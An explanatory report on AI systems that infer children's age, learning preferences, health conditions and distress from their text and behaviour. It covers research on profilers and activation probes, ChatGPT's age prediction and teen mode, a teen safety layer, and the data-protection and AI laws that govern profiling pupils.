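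These histories averaged 450 comments per user, but most comments revealed little. Khan and colleagues built a profiler that cites the posts behind each inference. For age, it typically cited 2.6% of a user's posts, which would be about 12 out of 450. A model could still infer the attribute 52% of the time from the cited posts alone, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts. Deleting a few revealing messages from a child's record could therefore protect the child more than deleting many ordinary ones.

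A single conversation reveals much less. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model, to describe the users behind 7,481 real conversations with chatbots. With its reasoning mode switched off, Kimi beat the majority-class baseline on only two of seven attributes: gender (59% correct, baseline 50%) and English proficiency (70%, baseline 59%). It was right about education only 33% of the time (baseline 60%). Like the profilers in the Clemson study, it gave the common labels too often.

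The amount of text probably explains much of the difference from the Reddit results. A tutoring program that keeps every chat has one conversation per child at the start and hundreds per child by the end of the year.

### When a teenager writes formally

Another peculiarity of schoolwork is that children write it for a teacher. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three answers to an extra-credit exam question about happiness, written by a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The boy's answer was the most formal. It began by calling happiness a concept with "numerous interpretations", while the man wrote mostly about wanting season tickets for ice hockey.

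In one test, the models matched the answers to the three writers. In another, they estimated ages without being given options. An estimate counted as correct if it was within three years of 17 or gave a range that included 17.

| Model | Gave the boy's answer to an adult | Estimated his age correctly | Average stated confidence when matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 8% | 26% | 67% |
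| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 33% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 17% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 81% | 0% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 0% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 90% | 0% | 88% |

Even Claude Fable 5 usually failed when it could not rule out two adults, though it was nearly always right when it could. Telling it that the answers came from a community-college biology exam cut its matching accuracy across all three answers from 94% to 69%. Reminding the models that people adapt their writing to the reader raised Claude Fable 5's accuracy to 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 63% to 84%.

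These percentages show that articulate teenagers are at risk of being misjudged. A system that treats formal writing as a sign of adulthood will tend to mistake them for adults, and may take away protections they still need. The percentages come from only three texts, one of them chosen because it defies the stereotype, so they don't show how often models misjudge teenagers in general.

The confidence figures do little to help catch these errors. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and only slightly. The explanations were no more helpful. When told the true answers, DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model, although it had made the most mistakes.

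### Estimates inside the model

A chatbot may adapt to a user's age without ever mentioning it. To look for such hidden estimates, researchers use probes. As a model reads a conversation, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h values are the activations, and the weights w and the constant b are learned from conversations whose authors are known. The probe computes one such score for each age group, such as "child" or "adolescent", and predicts that the user belongs to the group with the highest score.

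*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes probes for Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from 2023. The training conversations were synthetic, with a language model playing users of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes. The best probes were between 94% and 98% accurate. The researchers then showed the probes' readings to 19 real people as they chatted, and average accuracy rose from about 55% to 80% as the conversations went on. Seeing these readings may have changed how the participants wrote.

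High accuracy doesn't prove that the model has formed a picture of its user. If a synthetic child keeps mentioning recess, the word is in the activations because it is in the text, and the probe may be detecting only that. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring a probe against a floor, which is what simple features of the text already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full text could predict:

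share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose counting words gives 95% accuracy, the full text allows at most 99%, and a probe reaches 97%. The probe improves on word counts by only two percentage points out of a possible four. When Garg reanalysed the dashboard probes, wording alone predicted the users' attributes about as well as the activations did. The probes' scores therefore neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

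Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on two newer open models to infer user attributes from real conversations. Most of the probes beat the baselines in some of the later layers, but their accuracy was low. English proficiency was again the easiest attribute to infer.

Changing the activations is a more direct test of whether they affect the reply than reading them is. The dashboard let people correct a wrong estimate by editing the activations behind it, a method called activation patching. If the edit changes the reply while the rest of the conversation stays the same, the reply must have depended on those activations.

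Replies can also differ between groups even when the model hasn't estimated who the user is. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about matters such as salaries, benefits and medical care to the end of real conversations. The salaries that models told users to ask for differed by at most $571 on average between demographic groups, but by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The main cause was the conversation's topic. For example, models suggested higher salaries to people who had been discussing luxury travel than to people who had been looking for a job. Young people talk about job searches more often, so they got slightly lower figures, whether or not the model had worked out their age. Telling the models to ignore the user's characteristics helped only with political questions.

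Even if a school removed age and background from its stored profiles, these traits would therefore still have some influence through the topics that children bring up.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

ChatGPT is probably the largest system that profiles minors by their behaviour. In January 2026 OpenAI began using a separate model to estimate whether each account belongs to someone under 18. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) includes among the signals how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's current help page, adds the general topics of conversation. The estimate can override the date of birth a user has given, and it can change later.

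OpenAI moves users it judges to be under 18 into ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and restrictions launched in August 2026. It limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and content that promotes extreme dieting. It also shows no adverts. OpenAI says the system defaults to the safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age.

An adult placed in teen mode by mistake gets an email and can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, an identity document or, in Italy, possibly both. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had been put in teen mode and saw the check as an invasion of their privacy. They have to hand over evidence much more sensitive than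 the behaviour that the mistaken guess was based on.

The appeal helps only adults whom the system mistakes for minors. If the system mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult, the child loses the protections but has little reason to appeal, and a parent may not know.

Neither of OpenAI's pages gives an error rate. According to Sherwood News, The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder put the number of under-18s who use ChatGPT each week at about 100 million, so at that rate the system would class around 12 million of them as adults. The 12% figure dates from early 2026, and the system may have improved since. The reports don't say how often it classed adults as minors.

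It is also unclear which minors the 12% covers. Stated age is one of the signals, so children who gave their real age should be easy to classify. Those who claimed to be adults are harder to classify, and the prediction matters most for them.

*ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested this harder case. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then behaved like younger teenagers, sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days on puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and lifts from parents. None of the accounts moved to teen mode, even when testers wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this age in its replies, but the safeguards did not visibly change. A parent who saw such a reply could easily assume that the protections were on.

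Seven days may be too short for a system that relies partly on long-term patterns, and new accounts have little history. But a child who signs up with a false age also starts with a new account.

### A hypothetical base rate

When most accounts belong to adults, even a fairly accurate system can flag more adults than children. In a hypothetical example, a million accounts are registered to adults, but 5% of them, or 50,000, belong to minors. The system misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The second row shows a stricter setting, which flags an account on weaker evidence. All the rates except the 12% are invented.

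| Setting | Minors found | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Share of flagged accounts that belong to minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 12% of minors, flags 5% of adults | 44,000 | 6,000 | 47,500 | 48% |
| Misses 5% of minors, flags 15% of adults | 47,500 | 2,500 | 142,500 | 25% |

The stricter setting protects another 3,500 minors and restricts another 95,000 adults. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the restrictions prevent and how much trouble an appeal causes. Many people would accept the stricter setting if teen mode mostly blocks violent role play, but it would be harder to accept if every flagged adult had to upload a passport to use the product at all.

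Schools rarely face this problem because they know their pupils' ages. A tutoring program can get a pupil's year group from the school instead of guessing it from spelling.

### Dyslexia, attention difficulties and distress

Health is a more difficult case because a school often doesn't know whether a pupil has a condition. Dyslexia can show up in spelling and reading speed, and attention difficulties can show up in long pauses and abandoned exercises. Tutoring programs already record most of these signs. A profile entry such as "makes frequent letter reversals and avoids long texts" comes close to a diagnosis of dyslexia without naming it, and may bring extra legal duties.

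Such signs have other explanations. A child who misspells many words may be learning English, typing on a phone or only seven years old. Conditions could also be missed, since a spellchecker hides much of the evidence of dyslexia and a child who daydreams may still finish every exercise. The Connecticut and Clemson trials and the study of persistence among middle-school English learners did not compare their profiles with any diagnosis, so their results can't show how accurate such inferences would be. A useful test would need children whom a specialist had assessed, including many without the condition, and would report results separately for English learners.

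The evidence on distress is more concrete, though it comes from adults playing teenagers. Before testing ChatGPT, the Youth AI Safety Institute had child psychiatrists review 390 mental-health prompts, and they judged that 201 called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. On an account registered to a 13-year-old, ChatGPT for Teens gave a resource in response to 74% of those 201 prompts. It also gave one in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed it.

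The model may have detected a teenager's distress even when its reply didn't name a hotline. After teen mode launched, 94% of replies to the 201 prompts encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult, up from 87% before. The share that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23% overall, and from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression. The model itself may have changed between the two rounds of testing, so teen mode may not have caused these differences.

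ChatGPT can also alert a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's. Testers created more than a dozen new linked accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour, but no alert arrived. OpenAI told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. This may explain some of the missing alerts, but some of the accounts had been linked for longer. Two accounts with weeks of conversations about these topics produced four alerts between them, one of which arrived three days after the first serious disclosure.

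As with the dropout warnings in Wisconsin, the right balance between false alarms and missed cases depends on how the inference is used. A teenager can read an unnecessary hotline number in a few seconds, although the Institute warns that teenagers may stop reading these messages if they appear too often. A suicidal child who is missed could die, so it makes sense to show the number even on weak evidence. Alerting a parent needs more care because it might make things worse for some children, such as one of the Institute's test characters, a 14-year-old living with an abusive father.

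If a program wrongly stores a label such as "possible attention disorder", the label can affect the child's lessons for months. A missed case also does harm, because the child goes without support. But a program can respond to a difficulty without naming its cause, for example by offering to read a text aloud to anyone who reads slowly. If the difficulty persists, the program can suggest that a teacher take a look.

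### Profiles that protect

The best argument for inferring personal facts about children is that a system sometimes needs those facts to answer safely. A request for a strict diet plan means something different from a 13-year-old than from an adult, and different again if the child said ten minutes earlier that nobody at school likes them. A filter that checks each message separately will miss the connection between the two messages.

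Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SaplingGuard*, built a safety layer that uses such information before a chatbot replies. One language model keeps a profile of the teenager. Its stable part includes age, school performance, family situation and personality, and its changing part records the current topic and mood. The system then searches a list of 36 risks for those that fit the message and the profile:

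score = 0.65 × match with the message + 0.35 × match with the profile

A second model reads the conversation so far and determines which of the best matches apply. If any do, a third model rewrites the teenager's request to remove the harmful assumption and adds guidance for the chatbot. Risks found early in a conversation stay on the list for later messages.

The researchers tested this on 276 scripted three-turn conversations about subjects such as body image, academic pressure and family conflict. Across nine chatbots, the share of harmful replies fell from 17.1% to 5.3%.

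Most of that improvement did not require a profile. In a separate test with Llama 3.1 70B, the full system reduced harmful replies from 18.4% to 5.3%. Without the profile, it still reduced them to 6.6%, about nine tenths of the full reduction. The profile mattered more as a conversation went on. By the third turn, 3.9% of replies were harmful with it and 7.6% without it.

Tan and colleagues repeated the tests with ten different starting profiles, and the results hardly varied. This suggests that much of the benefit came from the changing part of the profile, such as the teenager's mood in that conversation, rather than from lasting facts about family or personality. If so, a system could delete the profile when the chat ends and still keep most of the protection. The researchers did not test the two parts separately.

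They also supplied the starting profiles, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a system wrongly infers a teenager's age or family situation. SaplingGuard sensibly leaves a field as "unknown" if there is no evidence for it. But it replaces a stable entry only when a new value has higher confidence, and in Lee's experiment the model with the highest average confidence was also the least accurate. If the model first infers with high confidence that an articulate 14-year-old is an adult, that entry could remain despite a good deal of contrary evidence.

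## Legal limits and safeguards for profiling children

The Connecticut team, Vaccaro and colleagues, worked from clicks partly for privacy, arguing that this method "avoids collecting sensitive data". They gave GPT-4 each learner's four choices between paragraphs, with no name, age, gender or school results. Parents were told in the consent form that the model would collect no sensitive personal information.

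This is a fair description of what the model received, but the researchers also recorded each child's screen and voice. A school product would have to go further and link the profile to a pupil's account to use it in the next lesson. Once the product stores "prefers to work alone" under a pupil's name, it holds information about that pupil, even if the clicks behind that label were harmless.

Leaving out the name also protects a child less as the record grows. If all 16 possible patterns of four two-option choices were equally common, about a quarter of the pupils in a class of 23 would have a pattern that no classmate shared. Twenty such choices can produce more than a million patterns, enough to give nearly every pupil in a school of 1,000 a unique one. Anyone with a copy of the same choices that includes names could then match the two records and identify the pupils.

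European law distinguishes ordinary personal data from special categories, such as data about health, ethnic origin and religion. A preference for step-by-step paragraphs is not in one of these categories, so the team's claim holds in that narrow sense. But most legal duties apply to all personal data, which the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), like the EU original, defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person".

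In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. The case concerned Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. A pupil's choices and the profile written from them resemble a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments.

Ordinary personal data can become sensitive if they reveal sensitive facts indirectly. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that publishing the name of someone's partner can amount to processing data about sexual orientation. By that reasoning, a profile entry that only hints at dyslexia could count as health data.

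### Profiling under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), has applied across the EU since 2018. It defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate a person. Its examples of what might be evaluated include personal preferences, interests, reliability and behaviour, so automatically building a learner profile of a named pupil counts as profiling.

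The regulation allows profiling under certain conditions. Whoever decides how to use the data, often the school, must have a legal basis, tell families what the profile is for and collect only the data needed for that purpose. Families must be able to see the profile, have it corrected and, in some cases, have it deleted.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Choosing the next exercise is probably too minor to count, but moving a child to a lower mathematics set could well be significant. It is less clear how the rule applies to an AI tutor that sets slightly too easy problems every day for a term, because each choice has little effect but together they can leave the child behind the class.

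Article 22 may still apply even if a teacher approves the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. A profile that a school follows almost automatically when it forms teaching groups might also be an automated decision for the same reason.

Recital 71, part of the GDPR's introduction, states that such decisions should not concern a child. Recitals guide how courts read a law but don't create duties by themselves. EU regulators treated Recital 71 as strong advice, not an absolute ban, in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017).

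The EU is revising the GDPR, but the existing rules still apply in early December 2026. The Council of the EU announced on October 21 that member states had agreed a negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the current definition of personal data. Talks on the final text are still to come. A draft from earlier in the year appeared to drop the proposed changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi.

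The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but later loosened Article 22. Since February 2026, its Data (Use and Access) Act has allowed most automated decisions with significant effects, as long as organisations tell people about the decisions, let people contest them and provide human review.

### Off by default in the UK

The UK also has a rule specifically about profiling children. It is one of 15 standards in the Children's Code, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces and which applies to online services that children are likely to use. Under this standard, *Profiling*, companies should switch profiling off by default unless they can show a compelling reason not to, taking account of the child's best interests. The standard counts preferences inferred from "past online choices" as profiles, a description that closely fits the Connecticut method.

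Companies don't need to let users turn off profiling that the service can't work without, but the ICO wants them to interpret this exception narrowly. A company could argue that its mathematics tutor can't choose suitable problems without estimating what a pupil knows. It would be hard to justify inferring learning style the same way, because the lessons work without it.

The tutor also couldn't put both kinds of profiling under one switch labelled "personalised learning". The ICO rejects such catch-all purposes and wants a separate setting for each kind. When a child turns one on, the company has to explain in suitable language what will happen to the child's data, and suggest that the child ask an adult if unsure.

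Some profiling can be on by default. The ICO gives the example of remembering that a disabled child needs subtitles or signing, and a tutor that remembers a pupil's need for text-to-speech would probably qualify too. It is less clear whether a tutor could, by default, analyse every pupil's spelling to find out who might need text-to-speech.

The code covers tutors that children or families sign up for themselves. It generally doesn't cover a company that handles pupils' data only on a school's instructions, but it may cover one that also uses the profiles to develop its own products. Either way, the ICO expects organisations to assess whether profiling is essential and how it would affect children's rights before they start.

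### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on uses it classes as high-risk. In education, the list in *AI Act Documents* covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". This seems to describe any AI tutor that estimates what a pupil knows and chooses the next lesson accordingly.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the phrase more narrowly. They distinguish summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which helps a student improve while learning. Only systems that contribute to a summative evaluation are high-risk under this heading, so tutors that adjust difficulty or give feedback are not. On the Commission's reading, the classification therefore depends on what a system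 is for, whereas Hooshyar and colleagues describe school education as a whole as high-risk under the Act.

The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page of worked examples, covers several systems that could contain a profiler:

| What the system does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Adapts materials to the needs and learning styles of neurodivergent students, without assessing them | No |
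| Writes a report after each unit that the teacher also uses when deciding grades | Yes |
| Recommends whether new students should join a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | Yes |
| Recommends placements for pupils with special needs, using data that can include reports on learning styles | Yes |

A learner profile that is low-risk within a tutoring system can therefore be high-risk when teachers use it to decide grades. A school that uses the system's profiles for placement, against the developer's stated purpose, could take on the developer's legal duties.

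The European Union's AI Act exempts some listed uses from its high-risk rules if the AI does only a minor or preparatory task. However, the Act's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* denies this exemption to any listed system that profiles people. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the rules by calling a profile preparation for a teacher's grading decision.

High-risk systems need human oversight, records of their operation and a stated level of accuracy. None of the product pages described at the start gives accuracy figures, so publishing them would be a considerable change. But these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the starting date for education from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended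 for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

The narrow reading of the education rules could also change. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19, interprets the Act but isn't binding on courts. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy.

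The EU AI Act's ban on systems that infer emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2, 2025. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm. An AI tutor that infers frustration from the way a pupil types could therefore break the law, but one that infers it from the words "this is stupid" probably would not, even though both would add the same entry to the pupil's profile.

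### COPPA and FERPA in the United States

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) generally requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect personal information online from a child under 13. Among pupils aged 11 to 13, like those in Connecticut, it would cover only the 11- and 12-year-olds.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended the COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies now need a written policy on how long they keep children's data, and they can't keep it indefinitely. They also need separate parental consent to share the data with another company, unless the sharing is integral to the service. A tutor that sends chats to an outside language model to get its replies could probably rely on this exception, but not if the other company also used the chats to train AI, because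 the FTC does not consider that integral to the service.

COPPA concerns information collected from a child. When the FTC proposed the amendments, it declined to add inferred data to the definition of personal information, but it noted that an inference can count once a company combines it with other personal information. COPPA would therefore normally cover a profile stored in a named pupil's account.

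Consent in schools also remains unsettled. The FTC has long allowed a school to consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for education. It proposed writing this into the rule but left it out of the 2025 amendments, so schools still rely on guidance.

A second law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), covers schools that receive federal education funding. It lets parents inspect their child's education records and ask the school to correct anything inaccurate or misleading. If the school still refuses after a hearing, parents can add a statement to the record.

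A learner profile is probably an education record under FERPA if the school, or a company acting for it, maintains it. In a 2002 case about pupils marking each other's work, the Supreme Court suggested that "maintain" means keeping something in a lasting file or database. FERPA might therefore not cover a profile that a tutor deletes after each session. It also would not cover a profile in an account that a child opened at home.

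Parents can't use the right to correction to overturn a grade or a staff member's opinion. If a language model writes that a child "gives up easily", it is unclear whether a school could refuse to change the sentence on the grounds that it is an opinion.

In December 2025 the FTC announced a settlement over data security with Illuminate Education, which holds student records for American schools. According to the FTC, a hacker used a former employee's login to get data on about 10 million students, including information about their health. The settlement requires the company to delete data it doesn't need and to follow a public schedule for deleting the rest. Although the case wasn't about profiling, learner profiles can leak in the same way, and a leaked profile is harder for a child to replace than a leaked password.

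### India and the United Nations

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires verifiable parental consent for everyone under 18 and bans tracking them or monitoring their behaviour. Taken literally, the ban would rule out almost every adaptive tutor, because a tutor adapts by monitoring what a pupil does.

The government's rules of November 2025 exempt educational institutions that monitor pupils for their educational activities or for safety. The exemption should cover a school's own tutor, but it is less clear whether a company that sells an app directly to families counts as an educational institution. The duties concerning children start in May 2027 under the timetable published with the rules.

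*General Comment No. 25* (2021), by the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, explains how the Convention on the Rights of the Child applies online. The committee calls on governments to ban commercial profiling of children, whether it uses their actual or inferred characteristics, and to make sure that automated systems don't limit children's opportunities or development.

Profiling a pupil to choose a fractions exercise isn't commercial in this sense, but using the same profile to decide when to advertise a paid upgrade would be. The comment is guidance for governments, so a parent can't use it directly against a company. The United States has not ratified the convention.

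### Profiles that pupils and teachers can correct

These laws give families various rights to see and correct a profile, but the right to see it is of little use if the company withholds the data. In October 2025 Austria's data protection authority found that Microsoft had not given a pupil full access to the data its school software held about her. A profile page that the pupil can open at any time would avoid such disputes.

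There is some evidence that seeing a profile can help pupils learn. Long and Aleven (2017), in *Enhancing learning outcomes through self-regulated learning support with an Open Learner Model*, tested an algebra tutor with 302 pupils in grades 7 and 8. One version showed pupils the tutor's estimates of their skills and had them assess themselves. Pupils with this version learned more in the smaller of two experiments, but in the larger one they did so only if they could also help choose their problems. The display showed skills, so the result may not apply to profiles of personality or learning style.

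Corrections can also improve a profile. In Berthon and van der Schaar's experiment, adding one sentence about a topic missing from the record made predictions of students' answers more accurate. But pupils won't always notice errors. Nine of the 23 Connecticut children picked the description based on the opposite of their choices. When a pupil objects to what the profile records about a preference, the profile should normally follow the pupil, but an objection is weaker evidence about what the pupil knows.

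Pupils may also enter false information on purpose, such as marking fractions as mastered to skip the exercises or claiming to find everything hard to get easier work. Some older tutoring systems deal with this by letting students challenge an estimate instead of overwriting it. The program then sets a few questions on the disputed skill and updates the estimate from the answers. This would also help a child stuck on easy problems, because a challenge would produce the harder questions that the tutor had not set.

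For teachers, the main drawback of checking profiles is the time it takes. Research that Hooshyar and colleagues cite found that teachers already spend significant time reviewing and fixing AI output. A teacher with five classes of 30 would need two and a half hours a week to spend one minute on each profile. It would help to show teachers only the entries that have changed or are about to affect a lesson, with the evidence behind them.

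A correction also has to remain in place after the next update. If the language model rewrites the whole profile after each session, it may restore the sentence that the teacher removed. The system should therefore store the correction separately and give it to the model each time it rewrites the profile.

### Expiry dates and displayed uncertainty

An expiry date on profile entries would stop an old judgment from affecting a child throughout school. Little direct evidence shows how long a profile stays accurate, but engineering students' learning-style scores shifted noticeably within eight months, and children may well change faster. One term seems a reasonable limit for a recorded preference, while estimates of knowledge need new evidence sooner.

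Each profile entry should carry the date of the evidence behind it, not the date the model last rewrote it. Otherwise, "likes stories" could look new every week because the model keeps copying it. Deleting an entry also has to remove it from any later summary. The drawback is that the tutor starts each term knowing less about the child and has to ask a few questions again.

Another safeguard is to show how uncertain a profile is, which affects how much weight people give it while it is kept. Zamanifard and colleagues recommend designing tutors to treat inferred learning styles as uncertain signals, but they did not test such a design. A confidence percentage helps only if it is calibrated, which a school could test by checking a sample of entries against new evidence.

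Percentages can also make a profile harder to dispute. In an example from the Article 29 Working Party, a computer places a patient in a group at high risk of heart disease. The patient may never develop it, but the statement about risk can still be statistically correct. Similarly, a parent can show that a child does not avoid word problems, but can't easily disprove that the child is "60% likely" to avoid them. The Working Party's solution is to let people add their own statement. A tutor could also leave out any entry that is little better than a guess.

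### Recording acts instead of traits

A profile entry that records what a child did is easier to correct than a label such as "is persistent", because a teacher can check it against the log. An objection to such an entry is also harder for a school to dismiss as a difference of opinion.

A detailed record of what a child did can be more intrusive than a label. For example, a record that a child asked for help at 11 p.m. on three school nights reveals something about life at home. The tutor should store only the details it needs for teaching, which usually don't include the time of day.

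### Giving every pupil the same options

A school can offer every version of a text to all pupils instead of using a profile to decide which version each pupil gets. Most of the evidence suggests that matching texts to learning styles does little for learning, so pupils would probably lose little.

In the Connecticut trial, GPT-4 took about nine seconds to rewrite a text, so extra versions are quick to produce, but checking them takes longer. The researchers watched each child's screen from another computer in case the model wrote something biased or off-topic. They had a button to replace the text but never needed it. A teacher can't do this for 30 pupils who each have a personal text, but can read two shared versions before the lesson.

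Reading both versions in advance would also address one pupil's worry that one might leave out something that comes up in a test. Some pupils will pick whichever text is shorter, so the teacher should check that both contain the same facts and are equally demanding. The software shouldn't store each pupil's choices after the lesson, or it will again be collecting the data for a profile.

### Keeping profiles out of grading and placement

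A wrong entry in a child's profile can do more harm in a placement decision, where it can put the child in the wrong class for a year, than in a tutor, where it can lead to a few badly chosen exercises. Keeping profiles out of placement decisions avoids that risk and, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, generally means the tutor falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules for education.

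Learner profiles are easy to keep out of automatic marking. The model that marks an essay should receive the essay and the marking criteria but not the profile. In one experiment, identical essays received different feedback depending on how the prompt described the writer, which is good evidence for this separation.

Keeping a profile from influencing grades is harder when the same teacher reads the profile and gives the grade, since the teacher can't forget the description. A school could have a colleague mark important work without names, but that takes staff time. Withholding the profile could also keep helpful information from the teacher. If the tutor's records suggest that a child needs support with reading, someone should follow this up. The tutor can flag the difficulty, and a specialist can then assess the child directly instead of relying on the profile.

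### Asking the child

A tutor can often learn a child's preference just by asking. A question such as "Would you like to see an example first, or the rule?" takes one click to answer, and the child knows what the tutor has learned and can answer differently next time. If the tutor saves the answer, that answer is still personal data, and the rules on parental consent still apply.

Zamanifard and colleagues point out that questionnaires are hard to repeat often or use with large numbers of students. This applies to 44 questions, but much less to one question at the start of an exercise. The questionnaire's reliability suggests that if the Clemson students had retaken it four weeks later, their answers would have matched their original active or reflective labels far more often than the models did. This comparison favours the questionnaire because the labels came from it, but the gap is large.

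Children's answers can be wrong too. Some will say what they think the teacher wants to hear, and others won't know what they prefer until they have tried both options. Even the adults in the flight study often made choices that contradicted preferences they had just stated. Inferring preferences from choices doesn't solve this problem, because the mismatch may come from careless choices as much as from mistaken statements.

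Inferring information about children is easier to justify when they can't or won't report it themselves. A pupil who adds fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators usually believes the method is correct, so the tutor has to find the mistake in the pupil's work. A child in distress may also be unable or unwilling to describe it, and waiting for a direct answer could be dangerous.

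Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that future pupils could steer a tutor with requests, such as for an explanation that uses a sports analogy. The tutor can grant such a request without building a profile. If the pupil wants sports analogies every time, the tutor can offer to remember that, show the pupil what it has saved and ask again next term.
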